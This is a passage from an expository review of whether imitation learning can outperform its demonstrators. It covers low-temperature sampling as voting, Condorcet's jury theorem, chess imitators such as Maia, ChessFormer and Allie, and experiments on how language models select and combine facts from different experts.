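and takes each of the others with probability ρ/n. The best action is the likeliest for any ρ below 1. If there are ten actions and the demonstrator picks at random 90% of the time, the best action has a probability of 19% and every other action 9%. The demonstrator is right 19% of the time, and an imitator near temperature 0 is right every time.

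This works even when errors are spread unevenly, as long as the best action is more common than any single alternative. It can be well short of a majority. But the errors must vary from one occasion to the next. If a driver always takes the same wrong turn at a particular junction, the data contains no other action there, and the imitator takes the wrong turn at every temperature.

Proposition 4 extends the result to a group of k specialists. Each takes the best action in one area and picks at random in all the others. In any situation, one of the k knows the best action and the rest guess, so the best action has a probability of

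1/k + (k − 1)/(k × n)

and each of the others (k − 1)/(k × n). With ten specialists and ten actions, the figures are again 19% and 9%. To the learner, this group looks exactly like one demonstrator who guesses 90% of the time, and a low temperature works for the same reason. The test must include situations from at least two areas, because a specialist who meets only familiar situations already has a perfect score.

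### Voting and the jury theorem

With many demonstrators, an imitator near temperature 0 in effect takes a vote among them in every situation. The vote can pick the correct action even when every demonstrator is wrong more often than not. Suppose two drivers should go straight on at a junction, but each does so only 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, one turns left and the other turns right. Averaged together, they go straight on 40% of the time, left 30% and right 30%. Near temperature 0, an imitator of both drivers always goes straight on, whereas an imitator of either driver alone would always take the wrong road. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their result with a similar pair of experts.

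The classic result about voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of them right, by an odd number n of voters. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ [ n! ÷ (j! × (n − j)!) ] × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with the sum running over every j greater than n/2

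where j is the number of voters who are right. If p is above one half, the probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0:

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem requires each voter to have the same chance of being right on every question. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a vote can do worse than the average voter even when the average voter is right more than half the time. For example, suppose 90% of people get each easy question on a test right, but only 30% get each tricky one right. If half the questions are easy and half are tricky, the average person scores 60%. A majority vote among 101 people gets almost all of the easy questions right and almost all of the tricky ones wrong, so it scores about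 50%.

When there are more than two possible actions, the best one can win with fewer than half of the votes. Suppose a chess player has seven possible moves, and 40% of the demonstrators choose the best. In one position, the other 60% spread their choices evenly over the six remaining moves. In another, 45% fall into the same trap and the last 15% spread theirs evenly over the other five moves. With the standard temperature formula, the imitator plays the best move this often:

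| Temperature | Errors scattered | 45% choose the same trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 24% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first position, sharpening raises the imitator's score from 40% to 100%. In the second, a moderate temperature helps a little because it removes the scattered errors before making the trap much more likely than the right move. At lower temperatures, the imitator chooses the trap every time. The best temperature for a whole game therefore depends on how often each kind of position comes up, and it need not be near 0.

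Voting can also fail when the imitator takes a separate vote on each control. Suppose three pilots each correct a slow descent with a different control, one with the throttle, one with the elevators and one with the flaps. Two of the three pilots leave each control alone, so the imitator moves none of them and the aircraft keeps descending. Voting on whole actions avoids this problem, and so does copying one pilot. The flight-simulator researchers copied one pilot because pilots can fly the same plan in different ways. Michie reports that in all four of the early tasks, the best imitators came from a single person's examples.

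Language models have the same difficulty, because the temperature acts on one token at a time and not on whole answers. Suppose 60% of writers correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, split evenly among three wordings that start with different words, and 40% just write "Sydney". The most likely first word is then "Sydney", at 40%, compared with 20% for each of the others. Near temperature 0, the model gives the wrong answer even though most writers were right. Sampling many answers at temperature 1 and choosing the city named most often would give Canberra.

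### Experiments with simulated experts and language models

Abreu and colleagues tested voting with their simulated experts, whose errors were independent by design. Each fact about the fictional world linked two things, such as a person and an occupation, and each expert had its own version of the facts. At 20% coverage, each fact had a 20% chance of being correct in a given expert's version. Otherwise, the researchers replaced one of the two things with another of the same type, such as the right occupation with a wrong one. The experts then wrote 10 million short paragraphs, using sentences with a fixed pattern. The model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which could not have learned the fictional facts beforehand.

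With 100 experts and a coverage of 20%, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. On a typical fact, about 20 of the experts agree on the right answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer usually gets the most votes. The jury theorem for two answers would predict failure here, because each expert is wrong four times in five.

The number of experts matters because each expert's errors are consistent. An expert with a false belief about someone's occupation repeats it in every paragraph, so only text from other experts can outvote the error. With ten experts, there is an 11% chance that none of them knows a given fact, and often only one or two do. Abreu and colleagues found that the model far outperformed the individual experts once there were enough of them.

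Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test with a similar design. Each example was a list of 100 random numbers, which a fixed rule assigned to one of ten classes. Five experts each used the same rule with random errors added to its weights, and a randomly chosen expert labelled each of 10,000 examples. A simple model trained on these labels beat the best expert when the temperature was low and the experts' rules differed a lot. When the rules differ little, there are few errors for the other experts to outvote. The model also had the same form as the true rule, an advantage that models of real human behaviour seldom have.

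They also tested existing language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored answers at several temperatures by whether the wording matched the reference answer exactly, how many words the two shared, and whether another language model judged them equivalent. Lower temperatures gave better answers, which is consistent with the removal of random errors. But the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it does not show whether the models exceeded any demonstrator. The stronger evidence from real human data comes from chess, where every player has a rating.

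There is some evidence that a learner should be trained on demonstrators' disagreements, not just the outcome of a vote. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of datasets in which several people labelled the same items. Models trained on all of the conflicting labels tended to do better than models trained only on the majority label or on items where everyone agreed. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people chose it. A model that learns the proportions keeps that information and can still choose the most common answer when it acts.

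### Errors that people share

Voting removes errors only if people make different ones. If the errors are numbers, such as mistakes in guessing a weight, the effect of shared error has a simple formula. Suppose that each person's error has variance v (its average squared size, if the errors are zero on average), and that any two people's errors have correlation c. The variance of the average of n people's errors is

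v × (c + (1 − c)/n)

Only the second part shrinks as the group grows. If c is 0.3, the average of 100 people is about as accurate as the average of three independent people, and the average of a million people is hardly more accurate.

Proposition 4 is just as sensitive to shared error. It assumes that people outside their own subject guess evenly among the possible answers, which in the example of ten specialists gives each answer a 10% chance. Suppose instead that one wrong answer is a popular misconception, and that non-specialists choose it with probability x and guess evenly among the other nine. The right answer then has a probability of 0.2 − 0.1x and the misconception 0.9x, so the misconception becomes the most likely answer once x exceeds 20%. Above that threshold, which is only twice the rate expected by chance, an imitator near temperature 0 gives the wrong answer every time, even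 though one of its ten demonstrators always knows the right one.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a subject often share misconceptions about it, so their errors are "rarely uncorrelated" and one cannot assume that a vote will always beat the individual experts. They do not measure this. Their own denoising experiment gave every expert independent errors, so its figure of over 80% does not show how well voting would work on human-written text.

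A low temperature also amplifies any misconception that is the most common answer in its context. If 45% of writers repeat a myth and 40% give the correct answer, a model that learned these proportions repeats the myth 45% of the time at temperature 1 and every time near 0, where it is less accurate than the writers it learned from. Changing the temperature never changes which answer is most likely. The correct answer becomes the most likely only if the underlying probabilities change, for example because people who know the subject write more about it than people who do not.

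## Chess and other games learned only from human play

Online chess is a good place to test the demonstrator cap because websites record every move and rate every player. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time, according to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024).

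Most of the research uses games from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess rates players separately in bullet (about a minute per player for the whole game), blitz (3 to 8 minutes), rapid (8 to 15) and classical (longer). *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports an average Lichess rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. The strongest human players are rated around 3000.

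### Maia

The same paper introduced Maia, a family of nine neural networks that each imitate players at a different level. The researchers sorted Lichess games into rating bands 100 points wide, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games between players in the same band. They trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. Each network receives the current position and the last six moves by each side, and assigns a probability to every possible move.

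Each version of Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely for players of one level. It is therefore an imitator at a temperature near 0, and its choice is in effect a vote among those players. It doesn't look ahead, whereas chess engines such as Stockfish examine huge numbers of possible continuations before each move.

The researchers wanted a program that makes mistakes like people do, so they measured how often it picked the move the person had played. The best networks matched the person's move about 53% of the time, compared with at most 46% for the chess engines they tested. Most networks were best at predicting players slightly above their own rating band. The 1100 network, for example, did best on players in the 1200s, and the 1500 network on players in the 1700s. The most common move among players of one level seems to be typical of somewhat better players.

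Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia network is stronger than the people it learned from. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Three of the networks play on Lichess as the bots maia1, maia5 and maia9, so anyone can check this claim. The ratings below are from Lichess game lists and profile pages in May and June 2024, except for maia5's bullet rating, which is from another Lichess profile, and maia9's classical rating, which is from a player's blog post, *Arduino Team*.

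| Bot | Training band | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1588 | 1432 | 1513 | 1582 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1686 | – | 1694 | 1637 |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | – | 1644 | – | 1728 |

The weakest bot is between 230 and 390 points above the top of its band, and the middle one is less than 100 points above its band. The strongest, maia9, is well below the players it learned from. Lichess rated it 1686 in blitz in April 2026, more than 200 points short of 1900. The makers' remark is therefore right about the 1100 network but, on these figures, wrong about the 1900 one.

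However, the bots' public ratings may understate their strength. Maia Chess, the project's documentation, explains that the networks always play the same move in a given position, so the bots use prepared openings for variety. A person who finds a way to win could still repeat it whenever the same opening comes up, and the bot would lose rating points without playing any worse.

The strongest network did better in a controlled study. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) had volunteers on Lichess play blitz games against whichever Maia was closest to their own level, then calculated Maia's rating from the results. Maia performed at 1251 against players rated about 1100, roughly matched players up to 2100, and scored 12.5% against players above 2400. A player with the 1900 network's public rating of 1686 should score less than 2% against such opponents,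 so the study and the public rating can't both be accurate for that network.

The 1100 network is clearly better than its demonstrators in both sets of figures. The 1900 network is worse than its demonstrators in one set, and about equal to them or somewhat better in the other.

The nine networks also play more alike than one would expect from their training bands. The 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move 65% of the time. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 gave three of the networks 20,552 puzzles, in which the solver has to find a winning or saving move, and counted a puzzle as solved if the first move was right. The 1100, 1500 and 1900 networks performed at ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435, so training on players rated 800 points higher made almost no difference to their puzzle solving.

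Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single one that receives both players' ratings along with the position. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million rapid games. As they raised the player's rating, the probability of the correct move rose steadily in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and in about 1% for the original networks. In a given position, an original network trained on higher-rated players' games was therefore not reliably more likely to choose the correct move. Tang and colleagues tested how well Maia-2 predicts human moves, not how well it plays, so their results add little direct evidence on whether imitation can exceed its demonstrators' competence.

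### ChessFormer

Maia's strength was a by-product, but Zhang and colleagues designed their chess experiment to test the cap itself. They took about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained three separate models, excluding games by players rated above 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models are named ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 after these limits. Each is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

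The models learned chess as text. A game is a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model predicts each character from those before it. It isn't given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. The training text includes each game's result only after the last move, so the model can't use it to predict that game's moves.

To get opponents of known strength for the models, the researchers first had three weakened levels of Stockfish play several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess. The levels earned ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

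At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Under the standard rating formula, ChessFormer 1000's lead of 500 points over the best players in its training data corresponds to a score of about 95%, so it should beat them almost every time. ChessFormer 1300's lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76%. These two models exceeded their limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts, and ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

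The researchers then looked for the source of the improvement. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. At each of its roughly 3,800 moves, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move and ranked the moves available:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
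|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The chance of winning rises by an average of only 2.15 percentage points. It changes little in most positions and rises by more than 5 points in a few.

But this is the gain on a single move, and the model made about 38 moves in a game, so the gains add up to about 82 percentage points. The chance of winning can't rise by that much, because the opponent also makes mistakes and a player who is already losing has little left to lose. Still, the sum shows how a small average gain per move can add up to hundreds of rating points.

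Even at the lowest temperature, the model plays Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time, and a third of its moves are outside Stockfish's top five. It improved mostly by playing fewer bad moves, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' caution that removing errors is not evidence of new ideas.

### Why a few blunders matter so much

A blunder is a move that throws away a large part of a player's chances. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define it as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. If a player blunders on 5% of moves, the chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is

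0.95⁴⁰ = 13%

At a rate of 1%, it is

0.99⁴⁰ = 67%

Both players choose a sound move at least 95% of the time, so they would be hard to tell apart from only a few moves. But over a whole game, the first player makes two blunders on average and the second makes 0.4.

Low temperatures can produce a drop of this size if most blunders are individual slips. Suppose every player falls for the same trap in 1% of positions, and 4% of players blunder in each of the others. The players then blunder on about 5% of their moves overall, while an imitator near temperature 0 blunders only in the traps, on 1% of its moves.

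Real blunders are partly predictable. Maia Chess's *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move about 25% of the time. In those cases, Maia would have played the same blunder, because it plays the move it ranks as most likely. *Introducing Maia* adds that if weaker players differed from stronger ones only by blundering at random more often, no model could have learned to predict their blunders.

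This figure gives a rough idea of how much a vote could help. Let b be the share of moves on which people blunder, and m the share of those blunders that match the imitator's likeliest move. Let q be the share of players who make the blunder in positions where it is the likeliest move. The imitator near temperature 0 then blunders on a share of moves equal to

b × m ÷ q

The formula divides by q because the imitator falls into a common trap every time, while some people avoid it. If b is 5%, m is 25% and q is 50%, the imitator blunders on 2.5% of moves. It plays 40 moves without a blunder 36% of the time, compared with 13% for its demonstrators. If only a quarter of players fall into the typical trap, q equals m and the imitator blunders as often as its demonstrators.

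The value of q is a guess, based on Maia's top prediction matching the human's move about half the time overall. Milder mistakes are easier to predict than terrible ones, which suggests that different players make the same ones more often and that voting removes fewer of them.

### Other explanations for the gain

People on Lichess play against the clock, and many of their mistakes come from hurrying. An imitator does not have to hurry, so ChessFormer might be no better than its demonstrators would be with more time.

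Maia provides a partial test of whether time pressure explains the effect, because its training data excluded bullet games and every move made after either player had less than 30 seconds left. The weakest Maia still plays far above the rating band it was trained on, so moves rushed in the final seconds can't account for the whole effect. If the clock were the main cause, the bots should also do best at the fastest speeds, but maia1 has almost the same rating in classical as in bullet, and its lowest rating is in blitz. This comparison is weak evidence because the ratings for different speeds come from different groups of players and are not on a common scale.

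Blitz players are somewhat rushed even with minutes left, so the data can't show how well they would play with an hour to think. The models exceed the demonstrators' recorded play, which is enough to break the cap because the cap concerns the score of the recorded behaviour. This leaves open whether the models have learned anything about chess that a careful 1000-rated player doesn't know.

Some demonstrators may also have been better than their ratings. Among a very large number of players, some stronger ones will be rated below 1000 because of bad luck, rapid improvement or deliberate losses. Newcomers are a smaller problem because Lichess starts them at 1500, so they have to lose repeatedly before their games can enter the lowest group.

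If ratings are typically off by, say, 75 points, then ChessFormer 1000's lead of 500 points is more than six times the typical error, and luck alone would rarely give a player that strong a rating low enough to be included in the training data. ChessFormer 1300's lead of 200 points is less than three times the error, so its data may well include some players as good as the model. Rating errors also don't explain why the same model falls below its limit at temperature 1. The evidence suggests that ChessFormer 1000 is better than nearly all of its demonstrators, and probably better than any whose rating was accurate.

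ChessFormer's rating also depends on a chain of comparisons. The Maia bots got their ratings from games against people, Stockfish from games against the bots, and ChessFormer from games against Stockfish. An error at any step therefore affects ChessFormer's rating. Such errors could be large, since maia9's public rating and its results in the controlled study differ by hundreds of points. An error of 200 points would erase ChessFormer 1300's advantage.

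The comparison between temperatures is more reliable, because each model's ratings came from games against the same opponents at every setting. If the scale overstated ratings by several hundred points, ChessFormer 1000 would probably have appeared to beat its limit at temperature 1 as well, and it did not. However, at temperature 1 the model also makes errors that no human made, such as writing an illegal move, and these could hide an inflated scale.

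ChessFormer also played only against Stockfish, which makes different mistakes from a person even when weakened, so a model that does well against it might do worse against people. The Maia bots, by contrast, earned their ratings mostly against people, and the weakest one was rated above its band by a margin of the same order as ChessFormer's. The experiments have different defects, so the basic finding for weak players is hard to dismiss.

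### Why the gain shrinks as the players get better

ChessFormer 1500 did not outplay its demonstrators, and neither did Maia 1900, judging by its public rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that 1500-rated players do not resemble 2000-rated players in this way. If so, a vote among 1500-rated players would remove fewer random errors.

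To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. The measure was normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a) ÷ log₂ n

Here p(a) is the share of players who chose move a, and n is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average H was highest for players rated under 1000, lower for those under 1300 and lowest for those under 1500, as the explanation predicts.

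But H also rises when players vary among good moves. White has 20 legal first moves. If half of all players push the king's pawn and half the queen's pawn, H is 0.23, although both moves are good and a vote between them gains nothing. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat and many games are decided. With only three models to compare, any other quantity that changes steadily with rating would fit the result equally well.

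A limit on the models could also explain it. All three ChessFormers played at about 1500 or below, whatever the rating limit on their training data. Perhaps a network of that size, playing from text without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 by imitation. Two of the models would then exceed their demonstrators because those demonstrators were weaker than the network's limit. The Maia networks' blitz ratings are similarly close, only about 200 points apart, although their training bands span 800 points.

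Evidence from larger networks supports this second account. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a single network for all skill levels, trained on blitz games up to July 2025. (Its Chessformer design is unrelated to the ChessFormer models.) The largest version has 79 million parameters and predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system. The improvement over earlier systems that don't look ahead reaches about 5 percentage points for very strong players but is small for weak and average ones.

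Monroe and colleagues explain the difference by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so prediction accuracy levels off at about 50% no matter how good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, so a better model still helps. Enlarging the network improved its predictions of strong players' moves several times as much as its predictions of weak players' moves.

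The same distinction explains the pattern in playing strength. An imitator gains by leaving out random errors, which weak players make most often. It loses when it fails to reproduce a good move. This happens more often with strong players, because they find many of their moves by calculating ahead, and a network that doesn't look ahead has to recognise those moves from the position alone. For the early Maia networks, the gain seems to outweigh the loss at a rating of 1100 and roughly balance it somewhere between 1500 and 2000.

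Lack of diversity in the data and limits on the model may both play a part. Training a much larger network on the games of players rated under 1500 would help show which matters more. If its rating rose well above 1500 at a low temperature, the original model's size would have been the main obstacle; if not, the data would be the likelier cause.

### The top of the scale

If imitators gain least from strong players, copying the best players may not produce a stronger player. The clearest measurements at this level come from Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built for the study that also tested Maia. Allie has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million blitz games, chosen to represent all skill levels about equally. The record of each training game began with the two players' ratings, so the researchers can prompt the model to play like someone of a given rating.

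They tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people, including the Maia games. The figures are the ratings that would explain each program's results:

| Program | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest network, likeliest move | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie at temperature 1, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
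| Allie with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Allie comes close to the proof's conditions when it imitates 1100-rated players at temperature 1, and it performs at 1134, almost exactly their level. Maia's network for the same level always plays the most likely move and performs more than 100 points higher. The two programs differ in other ways too, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

The second and third rows compare the same network, set to the same rating, at two temperatures. Against players rated 2500, always choosing the most likely move raises its performance by 124 points, from 2136 to 2260, so random errors still matter among players better than 99% of those on Lichess. But at temperature 1, Allie performs 364 points below the players it is supposed to imitate, so removing the errors closes only about a third of the gap. Without search, Allie at its best lost 75% of its games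 against players rated above 2400.

The last row adds search. Allie also learned to predict who would win from each position, and this version uses those predictions to explore an average of 50 possible continuations per move, with more where a person would think for longer. It performed at 2528, about equal to its opponents. The researchers emphasise that it learned only from human games. However, it learned to judge positions from the results of those games, and it used those judgments to choose its moves. Pure imitation doesn't use results, so this version's success is not a counterexample to the cap.

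A network can still play very well without search if its demonstrator is far stronger than any human. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of 191 million parameters, Leela-CF, to imitate Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Without search, Leela-CF reached a rating of 2374 when it took the move it rated most likely, and 2466 when it compared the positions that each legal move would lead to. These ratings come from games between programs, so differences of a hundred points or so between them and Allie's ratings aren't meaningful.

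Larger networks also did better in the same tournament, where three earlier networks that had learned from an engine's judgments scored 2044 with 9 million parameters, 2257 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. A network that imitates very strong players has a lot to learn before it matches them, and only then can removing their errors make it better than they are.

More high-quality human games would help, but they are scarce. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that Allie was limited mainly by the number of human games available, and that doubling the model's size had only a small effect on how well it predicted moves. Most online games are also fast, and even experts play below their best in fast games. Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess* says its current network can imitate any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. That range excludes the very best players, whom Tang and colleagues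 found difficult to model because of the depth of their moves.

Allie, the strongest of these human-trained players without search, is rated 2260, roughly 700 points below the best human players. The results for weak players show that an imitator can beat the players it learned from, but they do not show that the same method would produce a superhuman player from world champions' games.

### Go and StarCraft

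AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began with a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. DeepMind then improved the program through games against itself and added search. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. For comparison, the developers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one soon played much better Go.

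AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, also started by imitating human games. The version trained only by imitation was better than most players but well below its best demonstrators. After further training with reinforcement learning, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league.

In both Go and StarCraft, training on game results took a program further than imitation had. Neither comparison shows whether an imitator can beat its own demonstrators, because the developers used imitation as a starting point and did not try to produce the strongest player they could with it. A more direct test would train a program only on the games of weak Go or StarCraft players, as Zhang and colleagues did in chess, and compare its strength at several sampling temperatures with theirs.

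## Drawing on different specialists and combining what they know

Lawyers write most of the text on contract law, so an imitator answers legal questions roughly as a lawyer would. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. It can overcome a misconception that most people share, as long as those people seldom write about the subject.

No single specialist can answer some questions, because one person knows part of what the answer requires and someone else knows the rest. Answering them requires combining what different people know, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization. This is much harder for imitators.

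### A lawyer, a doctor and their imitator

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. The lawyer writes 80% of the texts on law and the doctor 80% of the texts on medicine. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator answers a legal question as the lawyer would 80% of the time and as the doctor would 20% of the time, so it is right

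0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

of the time. The same sum applies to medicine:

| | Law | Medicine | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Doctor | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Imitator | 82% | 82% | 82% |

This is consistent with the proof of the demonstrator cap, which assumes that each expert's share of the text is the same in every situation. Within each field, the imitator still scores below the better expert. If both experts wrote equally often about everything, the imitator would score 70%.

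At temperature 1, selection could reach at most 90% here, and only if the lawyer never wrote about medicine and the doctor never wrote about law.

### A necessary condition

Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues gives a condition for two experts, a and b. Let g(a | x) be the share of the training text on question x that comes from expert a, and let rₐ(x) be the average score of that expert's answers to it. An imitator at temperature 1 can beat both experts only if

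E[ (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. Roughly, the experts must write more about the questions they answer better. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both fields, so the condition holds.

The proof starts from the imitator's lead over each expert. On any question, the imitator's score is the average of the experts' scores, weighted by their shares of the text. Subtracting each expert's own score gives

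Lead over a = E[ g(b | x) × (r_b(x) − rₐ(x)) ]

Lead over b = E[ g(a | x) × (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) ]

If the imitator beats both experts, both leads are positive, and so is their sum, which is the expression in the theorem.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the imitator to beat both experts, because the sum can be positive when one lead is negative. The sum is twice the imitator's lead over the two experts' average, so the condition guarantees only that the imitator beats that average.

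Suppose the lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 70% on medicine, while the doctor is right 30% of the time on law and 80% on medicine. With the same shares of the text as before, the imitator scores 78% in each field. The expression in the theorem is 0.21, so the condition holds, but the lawyer still does better than the imitator, with 80% overall. The condition can also hold without specialization. If the better of two experts writes 60% of the text on every subject, the expression is positive, but the cap still applies in full.

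### The selection experiment

Abreu and colleagues tested selection in the same fictional world as their voting experiment. It has roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 invented people, places and other things. They grouped closely connected facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert an accuracy level, s, for every cluster. Overall, each expert knew 1% of the facts in some runs and 10% in others.

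A setting called α (alpha) controlled how strictly the experts kept to their subjects. When an expert wrote about something, each fact about it went into the text with probability

α × s + (1 − α)

If α is 1, experts never mention facts from clusters they know nothing about. If α is 0.8, they include each of those facts 20% of the time, and usually get it wrong. The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1 and trained the model on a million paragraphs. With enough experts, it answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy rose steadily with α.

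A simplified case shows why α matters so much. Suppose there are 100 experts, each fact is known to exactly one of them, and a tenth of the other 99 share the same misconception about it. The right answer and the misconception then make up these shares of everything the experts write about the fact:

| α | Right answer | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 10% |
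| 0 | 1% | 10% |

When α is above about 0.9, the right answer is more common than the misconception, so an imitator near temperature 0 outputs it every time. Selection and a low temperature therefore work well together.

Abreu and colleagues introduce selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but the simulated experts in their experiment again made independent errors rather than shared ones. Abreu and colleagues also use temperature 0 by default and report no other setting for this experiment. Voting therefore probably contributed to the scores whenever α was below 1, and the experiment does not show how much selection achieves alone.

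For real authors, α is unknown, and on some subjects the least accurate people write the most. A language model may have another way to choose between sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises experiments in which models absorbed more information from reliable sources, which agreed with other training data, than from unreliable sources, which contradicted it. A model that learns this way can favour an accurate minority over a more prolific majority, but only on subjects where something else in the data shows who was right.

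### When two people each know half

To test generalization, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that require combining two facts. For example, one expert knows that Glimmerhold, a character in the fictional world, died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither expert knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The training data for an imitator of both includes each fact but not this question.

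The researchers gave each expert one cluster of facts and no false beliefs. They trained a version of Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also included up to 80,000 two-step facts, such as who governs the place where somebody died, in which a single expert knew both halves. These taught the model the form of the question. The test used about 65,000 two-step facts whose halves belonged to different experts. The results were as follows:

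| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from how often answers occur | 20% |
| Model trained on all 80,000 two-step facts | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Model that writes out the intermediate step | over 60% |

Accuracy rose with the number of two-step examples, but each expert knows only a limited number of connected pairs of facts from which to make them. Rephrasing the examples had no effect. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so its failures came from combining them.

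Abreu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect better. A learner can memorise every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. Two-step facts can greatly outnumber single ones. For example, if ten people died in a city and the encyclopaedia lists five facts about that city, those 15 facts combine into 50 two-step ones. Chaining becomes the simpler solution once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed space needed to store the rule, and a learner biased towards simple solutions should then learn to chain. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 single facts, so the model should have learned to chain unless the rule takes up a great deal of space, but at 34% it mostly had not.

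Writing out the step helps because it turns generalization into selection. The model first writes "Galadron Abyss", which the first expert could have supplied, and then says who governs Galadron Abyss, which the second expert could have supplied. Somebody in the training data could answer each question, so the imitator only has to answer each as the right person would. This is still imitation if the training data contain examples of people working in steps, as they did here. But some of the difficulty remained, since a model that fully turned the task into selection would have scored close to 100%, given how well it knew the single facts.

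### Facts from separate documents

The same problem appears in larger models. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They put the two facts in separate documents, rephrased each fact 30 times and added 450 worked examples about other couples. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

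The models did better when both facts appeared in one document, or when one was a real fact learned in their original training. In the second case, a smaller Llama model answered correctly about 20% of the time. It had learned about 65% of the real facts involved, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts correctly.

Later experiments suggest that a model's ability to combine a fact with others depends on whether its training data already used that fact in combination. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled about 97% of single facts but almost never answered two-step questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?". The researchers then added sentences that combined facts about some of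 the people. The best mixture raised accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to 76%, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2%. The models still failed at three-step questions about either group.
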